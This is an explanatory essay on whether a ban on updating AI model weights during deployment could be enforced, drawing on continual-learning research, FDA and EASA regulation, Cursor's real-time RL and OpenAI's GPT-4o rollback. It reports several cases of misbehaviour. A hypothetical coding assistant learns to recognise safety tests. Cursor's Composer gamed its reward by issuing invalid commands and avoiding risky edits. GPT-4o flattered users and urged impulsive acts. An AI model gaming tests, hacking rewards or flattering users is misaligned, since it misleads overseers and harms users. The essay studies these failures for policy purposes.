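# Can a Ban on Updating AI Models' Weights During Deployment Be Enforced?

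## What a ban on weight updates would forbid, and whom it would bind

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers and a program that computes with them. The numbers are the model's weights. They determine which word the model is likely to produce next, and through that almost everything else about it: what it knows, how well it reasons, which requests it refuses. Developers set the weights by training. They show the model text, measure how badly it predicted what came next, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. One step of training looks like this:

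W_new = W_old − η ∇ℓ(W_old)

Here ℓ is the error, ∇ℓ (the gradient) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, and in an ordinary model it reads the weights without changing them. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data.

A frozen-weights rule would be a norm or law that keeps training and inference separate while a model is deployed. It would not limit how much people use the model, but it would forbid in-deployment weight updates, which are changes to the weights in response to data the model processes during use. Most models already run without such updates, out of engineering habit. Whether anyone could turn this habit into a rule and detect violations is a separate question.

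*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer stops training and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at one moment. Testers examine that copy, and the company serves the same copy to everyone. Models still change, but in separate steps. The company collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and swaps it in. The essay acknowledges that outsiders learn little about how often these swaps happen.

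### Three levels of learning in use

"Learning in use" covers several mechanisms, and a ban on weight updates would apply to only some of them. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mechanisms by where the learned material ends up.

In-context learning happens within one session. A chatbot answers the eleventh message of a conversation differently because it has read the first ten, and the effect disappears when the session ends. Storage-based learning leaves the weights fixed but adds an external store that the system can write to and read later, such as a chat app's memory feature, a folder of instructions that a coding agent keeps for itself, or a searchable collection of documents. Parameter-based learning changes the weights after release in response to the system's experience, and the change carries over into later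 sessions. A system can combine any of these three kinds of learning, and an operator can run the storage-based and parameter-based kinds separately for each user or pool all users' experience.

Pacchiardi and colleagues reserve the word "frozen" for a system that does none of the three kinds of learning and so would give the same spread of answers to the same question for any user on any day. A frozen-weights rule is much weaker. It allows the two kinds that aren't parameter-based, so a chatbot that keeps extensive notes on its users would comply. Even within parameter-based learning, it forbids only changes to the model's weights, while their category also includes changes to how the parts of an AI agent fit together.

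Their definition excludes one-off fine-tuning ordered by a user and new versions released by a provider, because neither involves continuous and autonomous adaptation. That scope is reasonable for research, but a regulator who copied it would exempt a company that retrains its model every morning on the previous night's conversations, as long as a person started the job.

### The reasons for freezing

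The Oxford essay makes its case with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Under current practice, CodeBot learns from code repositories, its developer freezes and tests it, and users work with the same model for months until a tested version 2 replaces it. In the continual-learning version, the weights shift slightly each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before release, testers found that CodeBot refused to write malware, gave only limited help with known software vulnerabilities, and wrote secure code by default.

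Six months later, CodeBot has learned more about exploiting vulnerabilities from security researchers who discussed them with it for legitimate reasons. Users, most of them honest professionals in a hurry, have pushed back on its refusals, and it has learned that people who push back should usually get what they ask for. It may also have learned to recognise the formal phrasing of a safety test and to behave more cautiously in response. No attacker was involved in any of these changes. The test report and the documentation published with it now describe weights that nobody is using.

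CodeBot is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured how fast a real assistant would drift in this way. The nearest evidence that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite comes from single, deliberate training runs. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour has made it misbehave in unrelated settings, and rewarding a "nerdy" personality made one model mention goblins more often. These cases show that training can change behaviour the trainer was not targeting, which makes drift under ordinary use plausible.

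Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to retest a system after every update once it adapts often and separately for each user. The Oxford essay adds that a model that learns from everything will also learn from being tested. It also argues that weight changes are harder to undo than changes to text memory, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The difference is smaller for an operator who keeps checkpoints and can restore last month's weights. But the operator has to notice the problem first, and restoring old weights loses everything useful the model has learned since.

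A second argument for freezing is that it lets the developer make the last change to the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post from a series on learning agents, describes this as a "last-mover advantage" that safety work has had until now. The developer gives the model its abilities, trains it to refuse certain things and tests the result, and no later learning can undo that work. If the model learns in use, the last phase of its training happens wherever its users put it, on tasks that no one chose with safety in mind.

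The post gives the filtering of training data as an example. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the original training set, but a model that learns in use can pick it up later. A malicious user could supply the material one item at a time, which is harder to detect than a fine-tuning request, where filters can check the whole dataset at once. Knoche (2026) also warns, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, that later learning could weaken a refusal even if nobody trained against it. Developers train refusals relative to the model's existing concepts, so if later learning shifts what the model counts as "harm" or "deception", the model may no longer refuse.

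Freezing weights also has drawbacks. A frozen CodeBot has no information about the software library released in March, and it repeats the mistake its user has corrected a hundred times. Freezing preserves flaws along with safeguards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists quick retraining after a model misbehaves in a new situation as a possible safety benefit of continual learning.

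How much companies would lose under a ban depends on how well text memory can substitute for weight updates, and there is little evidence on that. The post calls it plausible that readable, bounded updates (ones that cannot take the model arbitrarily far from the version that testers saw) would be enough for most white-collar work. It also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who holds that inventing whole new fields of knowledge could never happen through the context window alone. If text memory is good enough, companies would lose little and most would comply with little prompting. Otherwise, the ban would forbid something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the stronger the incentive to cheat. The post proposes no law, but expresses the hope that AI companies will choose not to release agents with unbounded updates to the public. It predicts that open-source developers will release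 them anyway once the technique is widespread, and that this will put pressure on the companies.

### How small an update can be

Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and many chips. An adapter avoids most of that. In the common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the trainer leaves a weight matrix W untouched and adds a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

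W′ = W + BA

If a layer's W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67.1 million weights. With a "rank" of 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, 0.39 per cent as many as W, and training adjusts only those. But the product BA has the same shape as W, so it can change all 67.1 million weights, though only in a restricted pattern.

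If that ratio held for every matrix, an adapter for a model with 70 billion weights would contain about 273 million numbers. At two bytes each, the adapter would take up roughly half a gigabyte, against 140 gigabytes for the model. Real models mix matrices of several shapes, so the figure varies. The operator can keep the adapter as a separate file and switch it on for one customer at a time, or permanently add BA into W, which leaves a model of exactly the original size and speed but with different weights.

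Now suppose someone trains such an adapter for a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. That is the text of several hundred books, or a modest amount of traffic for a popular product. A standard rule of thumb puts the arithmetic of training at six operations per weight per token:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A FLOP is a single floating-point operation. The figure is an upper estimate, because about a third of the six operations go into working out corrections for the weights themselves, and an adapter run skips nearly all of that for the base model. The total is therefore closer to 2.8 × 10¹⁹. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on this kind of work, so the upper estimate would take one chip 105,000 seconds, or about 29 hours. The model is too big for the memory of a single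 H100 at normal precision, so in practice the trainer would spread the job over several, and eight would finish in under four hours.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October 2026 price at $2.74 an hour on an index of completed rentals and gives a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The run would cost about $80 at the first price and $103 at the second. These totals leave out labour, data preparation and failed attempts, which could easily cost more than the chips. Even so, a rule that covers this run would forbid something a hobbyist could afford.

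### Where the definition gives way

The rule clearly permits text memory, so a model's behaviour could still change under the ban. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that safeguards already erode within long conversations, even though no weights change. A ban would shift learning from the weights to files that people can read, filter and delete. That is an improvement for someone worried about hidden drift, though the files are also easy to copy from one running model to another.

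Models whose layers change during use are a harder case. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that continues training during inference. It processes a long document in batches of about a thousand tokens, predicts each token from those before it, and takes a gradient step after every batch, as in ordinary training. Only certain layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each sits beside a fixed layer that preserves older knowledge. The model also trains on its own answer if the answer is long enough to fill a batch. The design is intended to increase speed, and on a document of 128,000 tokens, the 3-billion-weight version ran 2.7 times faster than a standard model of the same size.

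A literal ban on changing weights during use would outlaw this, and might outlaw much more. Tandon and colleagues point out that several existing designs, including linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, follow from the same mathematics, and that even the ordinary attention layer does under one choice of learning method. Qwen3.5, the open-weight model family used in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), already combines Gated DeltaNet layers with standard attention.

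The sensible place to draw the line is the end of the session. If the program discards the altered weights and the next user starts from the originals, the change affects only one conversation, as with in-context learning. If the program saves them, that is an in-deployment weight update. Pacchiardi and colleagues list test-time training under parameter-based learning without drawing this distinction, but a rule would need it. Even with this distinction, a lawful system and an unlawful one could differ by a single instruction to write a file. A session also has no natural length. Knoche suggests keeping a separate set of weights throughout a task that lasts several days, and imagines firms paying for checkpoints that learn continually from their code and internal messages. Knoche notes that expense is one obstacle, since providers serve many users cheaply by having them all share the same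 weights.

Defining the forbidden act by its method instead, as "training" or "gradient descent", would fail because a model can improve itself by overwriting its weights without computing gradients. Fan and colleagues showed this with an open model that has 27 billion weights. They blocked every tool for computing gradients, but gave the model its own graded answers to practice maths problems, a way to read and overwrite its weights, and up to 20 chances to run itself. In its best session, the model raised one setting by 0.5 in each of its linear-attention layers. Its accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent after a few hours on one chip.

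The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the preprint had not been peer reviewed and that the newspaper had found no independent replication as of 26 November 2026. It also notes that every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. In *Self-WSP* (2026), which used a much smaller model, each successful edit becomes part of the weights that propose the next one. The wording of a rule depends little on how well these methods work. Weights can change without training, so the rule's test has to be whether the stored numbers are different, whatever produced the difference.

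Even that wording would forbid too much, because every new version of a model has different weights. The rule has to permit a tested version 2 but forbid drift, and there is no natural boundary between releasing a new version each year and updating the model after each conversation. The coding tool Cursor has already shortened the interval between updates to hours. A legislator could set a minimum interval or require new tests before any new checkpoint reaches users. The second option would turn the ban into a testing requirement, and its strictness would depend on the tests.

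The ban would also be hard to apply because an update counts as in-deployment only if it draws on data from the model's use. Two companies could each run the $80 adapter job, one on licensed textbooks and the other on last week's customer conversations, and only the second would have broken the rule. The two adapters would be files of the same size, so an inspector who had both would probably need the training records to tell which one broke the rule.

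### Who would have to obey

At least five kinds of party could carry out that adapter run. The developer trained the original model and usually controls the update pipeline, which turns usage data into a new checkpoint through training and testing. A product company builds a service on a model, often someone else's, and has the users and therefore the data. A fine-tuning customer uploads data to a provider and gets access to an altered model, typically without holding the weights. The training host owns the machines used for the run, and may manage the whole job or only rent out chips without knowing what they compute. A self-hosting user downloads an open-weight model, which anyone may copy, and does everything alone, perhaps with training data generated by the model itself.

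A single update can involve several of them. For example, a customer's data might go through a host's machines into an adapter for a developer's model, which a product company then serves. Each of the four can say the others are responsible. Much of the argument over freezing assumes a developer that trains, tests and serves its own model, as CodeBot's does. A rule written only for that developer would not cover most of the people who can afford an $80 update.

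Enforcing the ban against any of these parties requires detecting an update, attributing it and being able to stop it. Someone other than the party making the update must be able to find out, within a useful time, that the weights have changed. A change in behaviour is weak evidence, because a new instruction, a memory file or chance can also change what a model says. An inspector who knows that an update took place must then connect it to a person or company that the law can reach, and show that it drew on data from use. The Oxford essay describes the same difficulty after accidents, when nobody can tell whether the original training or the later learning caused the harm. Finally, someone must be able to stop the update, by blocking the run beforehand or withdrawing the altered model afterwards.

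Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the next. An adapter posted anonymously on a file-sharing site is easy to detect but may be impossible to attribute. If its maker signs it, attribution is easy, but a thousand people may have downloaded the file by then, and an order against the maker will not delete their copies.

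## Medical devices and aircraft: regulators that already restrict learning in use

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft already limit learning in use. They had to decide what happens when a product they have approved starts to change, and were not trying to control AI in general. The American device regulator lets approved products change within limits it has agreed to in advance. The European aviation regulator's guidance covers only models that stay fixed after approval.

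### From locked algorithms to change control plans

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In an April 2019 discussion paper, the agency noted that the machine-learning devices it had authorised so far typically used "locked" algorithms. A locked algorithm gives the same result for the same input every time and does not change with use. The manufacturer could still retrain it, but any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needed a new submission to the agency.

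The 2019 paper proposed a way to avoid these repeated reviews. The manufacturer would describe its planned changes in the original application, along with the tests each change would have to pass. FDA would review this change control plan with the device, and the manufacturer could then make the listed changes without returning to FDA. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers all kinds of devices. The EU AI Act has a comparable provision for changes a provider plans in advance.

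FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; latest version August 2025) explains how the agency would apply the law to AI. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may take another route that satisfies the law. However, manufacturers must still get authorisation for any significant change unless they listed it in a predetermined change control plan and carried it out by the plan's own method.

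FDA warns that if a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally become "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to ship across state lines. The agency can then seize the product or seek an injunction.

### One device and its plan

Fibresolve is a program that reads CT scans of the lungs and helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease that is hard to tell apart from about 200 others. The FDA authorised version 1, made by the Californian company Imvaria, in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company produced version 2 under a change control plan. Imvaria staff are among the paper's authors.

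A plan opens with a description of modifications, which lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and how the device should perform afterwards. FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all of which must keep the device within its intended use. These can include retraining on more data from the same kind of patient, supporting another make of scanner, or adding a limited new input such as the patient's age. Fibresolve's first version used only the scan, and its update added a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath). The program then combines the output of the two networks.

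The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand. Imvaria trained the new network, version 2, on the same patients as version 1 and tested both versions on 300 other people, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 had to meet the original targets of more than 30 per cent sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it flags) and more than 80 per cent specificity (the share of people without the disease that it does not flag). A statistical test also had to rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more from version 1 on either measure.

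Version 2 passed. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent, meaning three more patients found and three fewer false alarms. The difference is too small to show that version 2 is better, but the results ruled out a ten-point loss.

An update could have been a few points worse than version 1 and still have passed. If each new version had to match only the one before it, small losses could add up to a large one. Imvaria avoided this by comparing version 2 with the version that FDA had originally authorised. Section 515C guards against the same problem when another company claims that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan. The company must compare its product with the version FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. Imvaria tested version 2 on the same 300 people as version 1, which makes the comparison precise. But a company that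 keeps reusing the same patients will learn which designs happen to do well on them, and passing the test will become weaker evidence that an update works on other patients.

The last part of a plan is the impact assessment, where the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how it will limit the risks. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues use the terms of the 2019 discussion paper to describe a plan with two parts, and they omit the impact assessment. One clear risk in their design is that some patients have no lung-function measurement. The program uses version 1 for those patients' scans, as it did for 29 of the 300 test patients.

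The public record is unclear about when FDA first authorised the plan. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, FDA authorised it with the original device. But FDA's database has a separate entry for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", short for predetermined change control plan, which the agency cleared on 7 November 2025. That entry may cover a revised plan or the first one. Even for a product with a named maker and a public file, an outsider would have trouble finding out which changes were lawful on a given date.

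A frozen-weights rule would also have allowed Fibresolve's update, which was an ordinary, tested new version. Imvaria trained version 2 on data from its development patients, and nothing in the account suggests that it used scans from hospitals running version 1.

### Updates that need no human step

FDA's guidance on these plans also explicitly covers devices whose software changes the model automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". StarFish Medical, a consultancy, reports that the 2025 version still covers them. A manufacturer must say in the plan whether a person takes part in each update, how often updates will happen, and whether all copies of the device will change together or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. For update frequency, FDA gives a range from once a year or less to continuous change as the device receives new data.

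FDA promises only to consider automatic updates. It notes that they add complexity, suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on how far the software may change itself, and recommends talking to the agency before applying. A scanner program that retrained itself every night on its own hospital's patients could therefore be legal if FDA had first approved the limits and tests, but it would break a frozen-weights rule. This makes American device law a poor precedent for a ban, though it is a precedent for requiring permission to update.

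Few manufacturers have asked for this permission. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices. The two studies evidently drew their samples differently, but only a minority of devices had plans in both. Neither figure measures how many of the plans allow automatic updates. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity and say the barriers to it have not been identified.

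A manufacturer could break these rules by changing its model secretly, especially if the program runs in the cloud, as Fibresolve does, where hospitals never see the weights. FDA relies mainly on records to detect such changes. Manufacturers must document device changes under a quality system, and inspectors can ask for the documents.

Users of a narrow device can also check for changes themselves. A hospital can rerun a set of old scans every month and see whether any answer changes. Fibresolve's two versions disagreed on about 10 of the 300 test patients. If that rate held elsewhere, a set of 100 scans would reveal an unannounced switch from version 1 to version 2 about 97 per cent of the time, even if the hospital saw only yes-or-no answers. The method works because a locked program gives the same answer to the same scan. It would not work for a chatbot, whose answers vary even when its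 weights stay the same.

### Aircraft: the approved version and its part number

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) deals with systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. It covers only offline learning, where training ends before approval and the model is frozen at the time of approval. It excludes online learning, where the system continues to learn in operation. Nobody may fly a safety-critical system without approval, and the guidance gives applicants no method for showing that a system that learns in flight is safe, so EASA has not had to forbid online learning.

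In November 2025 EASA followed the concept paper with a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which would give the industry detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers systems trained on labelled data (supervised learning) or unlabelled data (unsupervised learning).

Aviation uses configuration control to keep the certified version in place. Under the concept paper, applicants should identify and version everything that goes into a model, set a baseline, control each change from it, and archive enough to reproduce the result. A retrained model is a change to the approved design, so EASA or a design organisation authorised by EASA must approve it before an airline installs it. Maintenance staff check that the part number of the loaded software matches the approved configuration, and loading tools can also verify that the file is intact.

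This comes close to a working frozen-weights rule. If an airline loads an unapproved file, the aircraft no longer matches its papers, which is an offence whether or not the new weights are any good. Enforcement does not depend on anyone noticing that the system behaves differently. The check works because an aircraft is a physical object with a registration number, and the people who maintain it can lose their licences.

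### Certifying an update before anyone makes it

A regulator could avoid reviewing individual updates if it knew in advance how far the weights could move without harm. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues try to calculate this limit in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) and mention the FDA's change control plans as a possible use.

The method starts with a trained model and a property it must keep, such as accuracy on its original task. It then searches for a region around the current weights in which every setting keeps that property. In practice the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. A technique called interval bound propagation carries these limits through the network, layer by layer, and gives the worst answer any model in the box could produce. An optimiser enlarges the box for as long as this worst case stays acceptable.

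After that, anyone can train the model on anything. If training pushes a weight past its limit, the program moves it back to the limit. The guarantee holds for any data, including data an attacker chose, and however the update is produced, including edits made without gradients. An inspector with access to the weights could check compliance by comparing each weight with its limits.

The guarantee is statistical, because the researchers measure the property on a finite set of examples. For a property such as the error rate, which lies between 0 and 1, they require

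worst-case error on the examples ≤ δ − √( ln(1/β) / 2N )

Here δ is the highest error rate the regulator will accept, N is the number of examples, and β is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 examples and β at 1 per cent, the square root is 0.048. If the regulator will accept an error rate of at most 10 per cent, the worst model in the box may get no more than 5.2 per cent of the examples wrong. With 10,000 examples, that limit rises to about 8.5 per cent.

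Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small problems. One network had two convolutional layers of eight channels each, plus a final layer, and learned to recognise handwritten digits a pair at a time. For photographs they used a larger network but updated only the classifier at its end. In the language experiments they did not update the language models. Instead, they trained a single layer to recognise hate speech or sentiment from the numerical representations of text produced by models from OpenAI, Alibaba and others. The certified minimum accuracy was high enough to be useful in these tests, and the models usually exceeded it.

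A safe box can also prevent useful learning. In the hardest digit test, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20 per cent accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73 per cent when the researchers used sample data from that task to decide which weights most needed room to change. A developer who knows what the model will learn next can supply such a sample, but has much less information for choosing one when the model learns from whatever its users bring.

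Scale is a bigger obstacle. The calculated limits become looser with every layer, so the early layers of a deep network may get almost no room to change. A provider could in principle draw the box around only the 273 million numbers in the adapter on a 70-billion-weight model. But the adapter makes corrections throughout the network, and the calculation would still have to follow their effects through all the later layers. Nobody has shown that this would leave a box of useful size.

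Even a large box would certify only the property that someone chose to measure, averaged over the kind of example they tested. A certificate that CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, still refuses 95 per cent of a list of malware requests would give no assurance about a type of request missing from the list. The guarantee also depends on the trainer moving any weights that leave the box back into it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that publishers of open models could use the method to support their terms of use. A publisher could enforce that step for customers who train through its own service, but someone who has downloaded the weights can skip it.

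### What licensing depends on

Device and aircraft regulators can enforce their rules largely because of how these products reach the market. A general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT reaches the market under only some of the same conditions.

Every authorised device has a manufacturer that regulators can find. FDA's entry for Fibresolve, for example, gives the street address of its manufacturer, Imvaria, and the name of a contact. Large AI developers and most companies that build products on their models are just as easy to find. This condition therefore mostly holds for closed models, though the developer, host and product company would have to settle by contract which of them counts as the manufacturer. It does not hold for an anonymous user who trains a downloaded model at home.

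Approval before sale puts the burden of proof on the company. Imvaria had to convince FDA before it could sell Fibresolve, whereas anyone in the United States can release a general-purpose model without a regulator's approval. Existing device law does little to change this, because it defines a device by its intended use. A chatbot that answers questions about lung scans can fall outside that definition if its maker does not intend it as a diagnostic tool. A legislature could require similar approval for general-purpose models, and this would be workable for a handful of large developers. It would be harder to enforce against developers who publish their weights from abroad.

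Inspectors need a site to visit and a company with a reason to let them in. FDA inspectors can visit a manufacturer's facilities, and a manufacturer that refuses them can lose access to the American market. An AI developer also has offices, training logs and saved checkpoints that an inspector could examine if a law provided for it. But the inspector would have much more to look through. A device maker might change its model once a year, while a developer runs training jobs all the time, most of them legitimate work on the next version. An inspector would also have no reason to visit someone who rents eight chips for an afternoon.

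A maker can easily withdraw a faulty product that runs on its own servers. Imvaria could return every hospital to version 1 at once, and OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same with their own models. Aviation authorities can ground every aircraft of a type because they know where each one is registered, but nobody keeps such a register for copies of an open-weight model.

The number of products also matters. The 794 AI-enabled devices authorised over three years come to about five a week, which an agency with specialist reviewers can manage. FDA received the application for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" on 30 June 2025 and took 130 days to clear it. Case-by-case review could not keep up with an operator who retrained a model every night, producing 130 versions in that time, or with one who kept a separate adapter for each customer, producing many more.

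A change control plan is meant for this situation, since the regulator approves the method once and the company then runs the tests itself. But the tests need pass marks, and Fibresolve's were unusually easy to write because the program answers one question and surgical tissue was available for 94.7 per cent of the test patients to help establish the right answer. CodeBot writes software for thousands of purposes and has to judge whether a question about a security flaw comes from a defender or an attacker. FDA asks manufacturers for changes that are specific and testable, and "learns from whatever its users correct" does not meet either requirement. A regulator could still set pass marks for only a few dangerous abilities, but it would then be licensing updates to CodeBot based on a small part of what the model does.

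## Cursor: a product retrained on its users within hours

Cursor, a code editor with AI models that write and change software, has replaced one of its models as often as every five hours, each time with a version trained on users' reactions to the previous one. By comparison, the FDA took 130 days to clear one updated lung-scan program. Cursor has described its process publicly, which lets us examine how a frozen-weights rule would apply to a real product.

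### How user behaviour becomes new weights

Cursor began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, puts its traffic at over 400 million requests a day. RL is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores what a model does and makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score, or reward, comes from whether the user accepts the suggestion. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user has a chance p of accepting, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

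0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the highest expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

To change the weights, Cursor estimates the direction in which the average reward J rises fastest:

∇J = average of [ R × ∇ log π(suggestion | code) ]

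Here R is the reward and π is the probability the model assigned to that suggestion. The formula holds only if the suggestions come from the model being trained. After one update, the logged suggestions come from an outdated model, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users before it can collect data for the next step. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 rounds a day if the process never paused.

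The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Jain mentions no test that a checkpoint had to pass before release.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a larger model that edits files and runs commands on its own. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions, converts them into rewards and uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if the tests show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours.

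Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on the data of anyone who switches on "Privacy Mode". It may store and train on prompts, code and editor actions from everyone else.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The retrained model's code stayed in users' projects 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. If the figures are right, these gains are useful to a company, but losing them would be a small drawback of a ban.

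The training also taught Composer two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such behavior faster than a simulation would. That is plausible when a model stops doing its job, but users are less likely to complain about a change they like.

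The main pre-release test that Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, whose tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The other evaluations the report lists cover things like code quality, following instructions and coping with interruptions. All of these tests measure whether Composer is a good programming assistant, and none would show whether five hours of user feedback had made it more willing to write malware, the worry with the imaginary CodeBot.

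It is unclear whether Cursor still runs this cycle. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes new checkpoints several times a day, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has since acquired Cursor. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, about the newer model the two companies made together, describes ordinary training and testing before release and does not mention live user data. Even if Cursor has stopped, other companies could copy the method, since RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* is a published guide to building such a loop for a coding assistant.

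### Whose model it is

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) describes Kimi as an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* also calls it an open base model. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor's additional training accounts for 85 per cent of its computing.

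Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention that the model was built on Kimi, and the company confirmed this only after users had discovered it. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". The base of the first Composer, released in October 2025, is less certain. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that a Cursor researcher was evasive when asked about it.

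According to Moonshot's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), Cursor used Kimi through a hosted training and inference platform run by a third company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. A rule that bound only the original developer would therefore have applied to Moonshot but not to Cursor, which made the updates with Fireworks' help. But Cursor is easy to identify and serves Composer under its own name, so a law could hold it responsible.

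### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A slower update process can also go wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

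User feedback was part of the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to immediate "thumbs up" ratings (The Decoder, 2025). *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI forum, adds that the feedback signal was one of several changes that together weakened the main reward in training.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and so did a limited A/B test. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but OpenAI gave their doubts too little weight and released the update. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery, since people who enjoy being flattered tend to prefer the version that flatters them. Cursor's count of dissatisfied messages has the same weakness.

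OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, three days after the release. By 29 April it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users that day. It later promised an "alpha" testing phase and said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch.

Outsiders noticed the change without special access. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of ChatGPT praising virtually any idea, including destructive ones. But users could not tell whether new weights or new instructions had caused it. The public learned about the feedback signal and the testers' doubts only because OpenAI chose to publish them, and its fuller account appeared a week after the release. Flattery is also unusually easy to notice, and few users would have complained if the model had instead become slightly more helpful to burglars.

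### Three places to draw the line

Every Composer checkpoint is frozen while Cursor serves it. A law that only banned changing weights during inference would therefore allow the whole five-hour cycle, even though the cycle fits the definition of an in-deployment weight update. Cursor could argue that it is releasing a tested version 2, then a version 3 five hours later.

A legislator could set a minimum interval between versions, say 30 days. That would reduce as many as 144 Composer checkpoints to one, and it would especially disrupt Cursor's method, which needs fresh data after every step. The company could still collect a month of conversations and train on them all at once. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from an older version makes the model more likely to overdo whatever the reward favours, so the monthly update might be worse than the 144 small ones.

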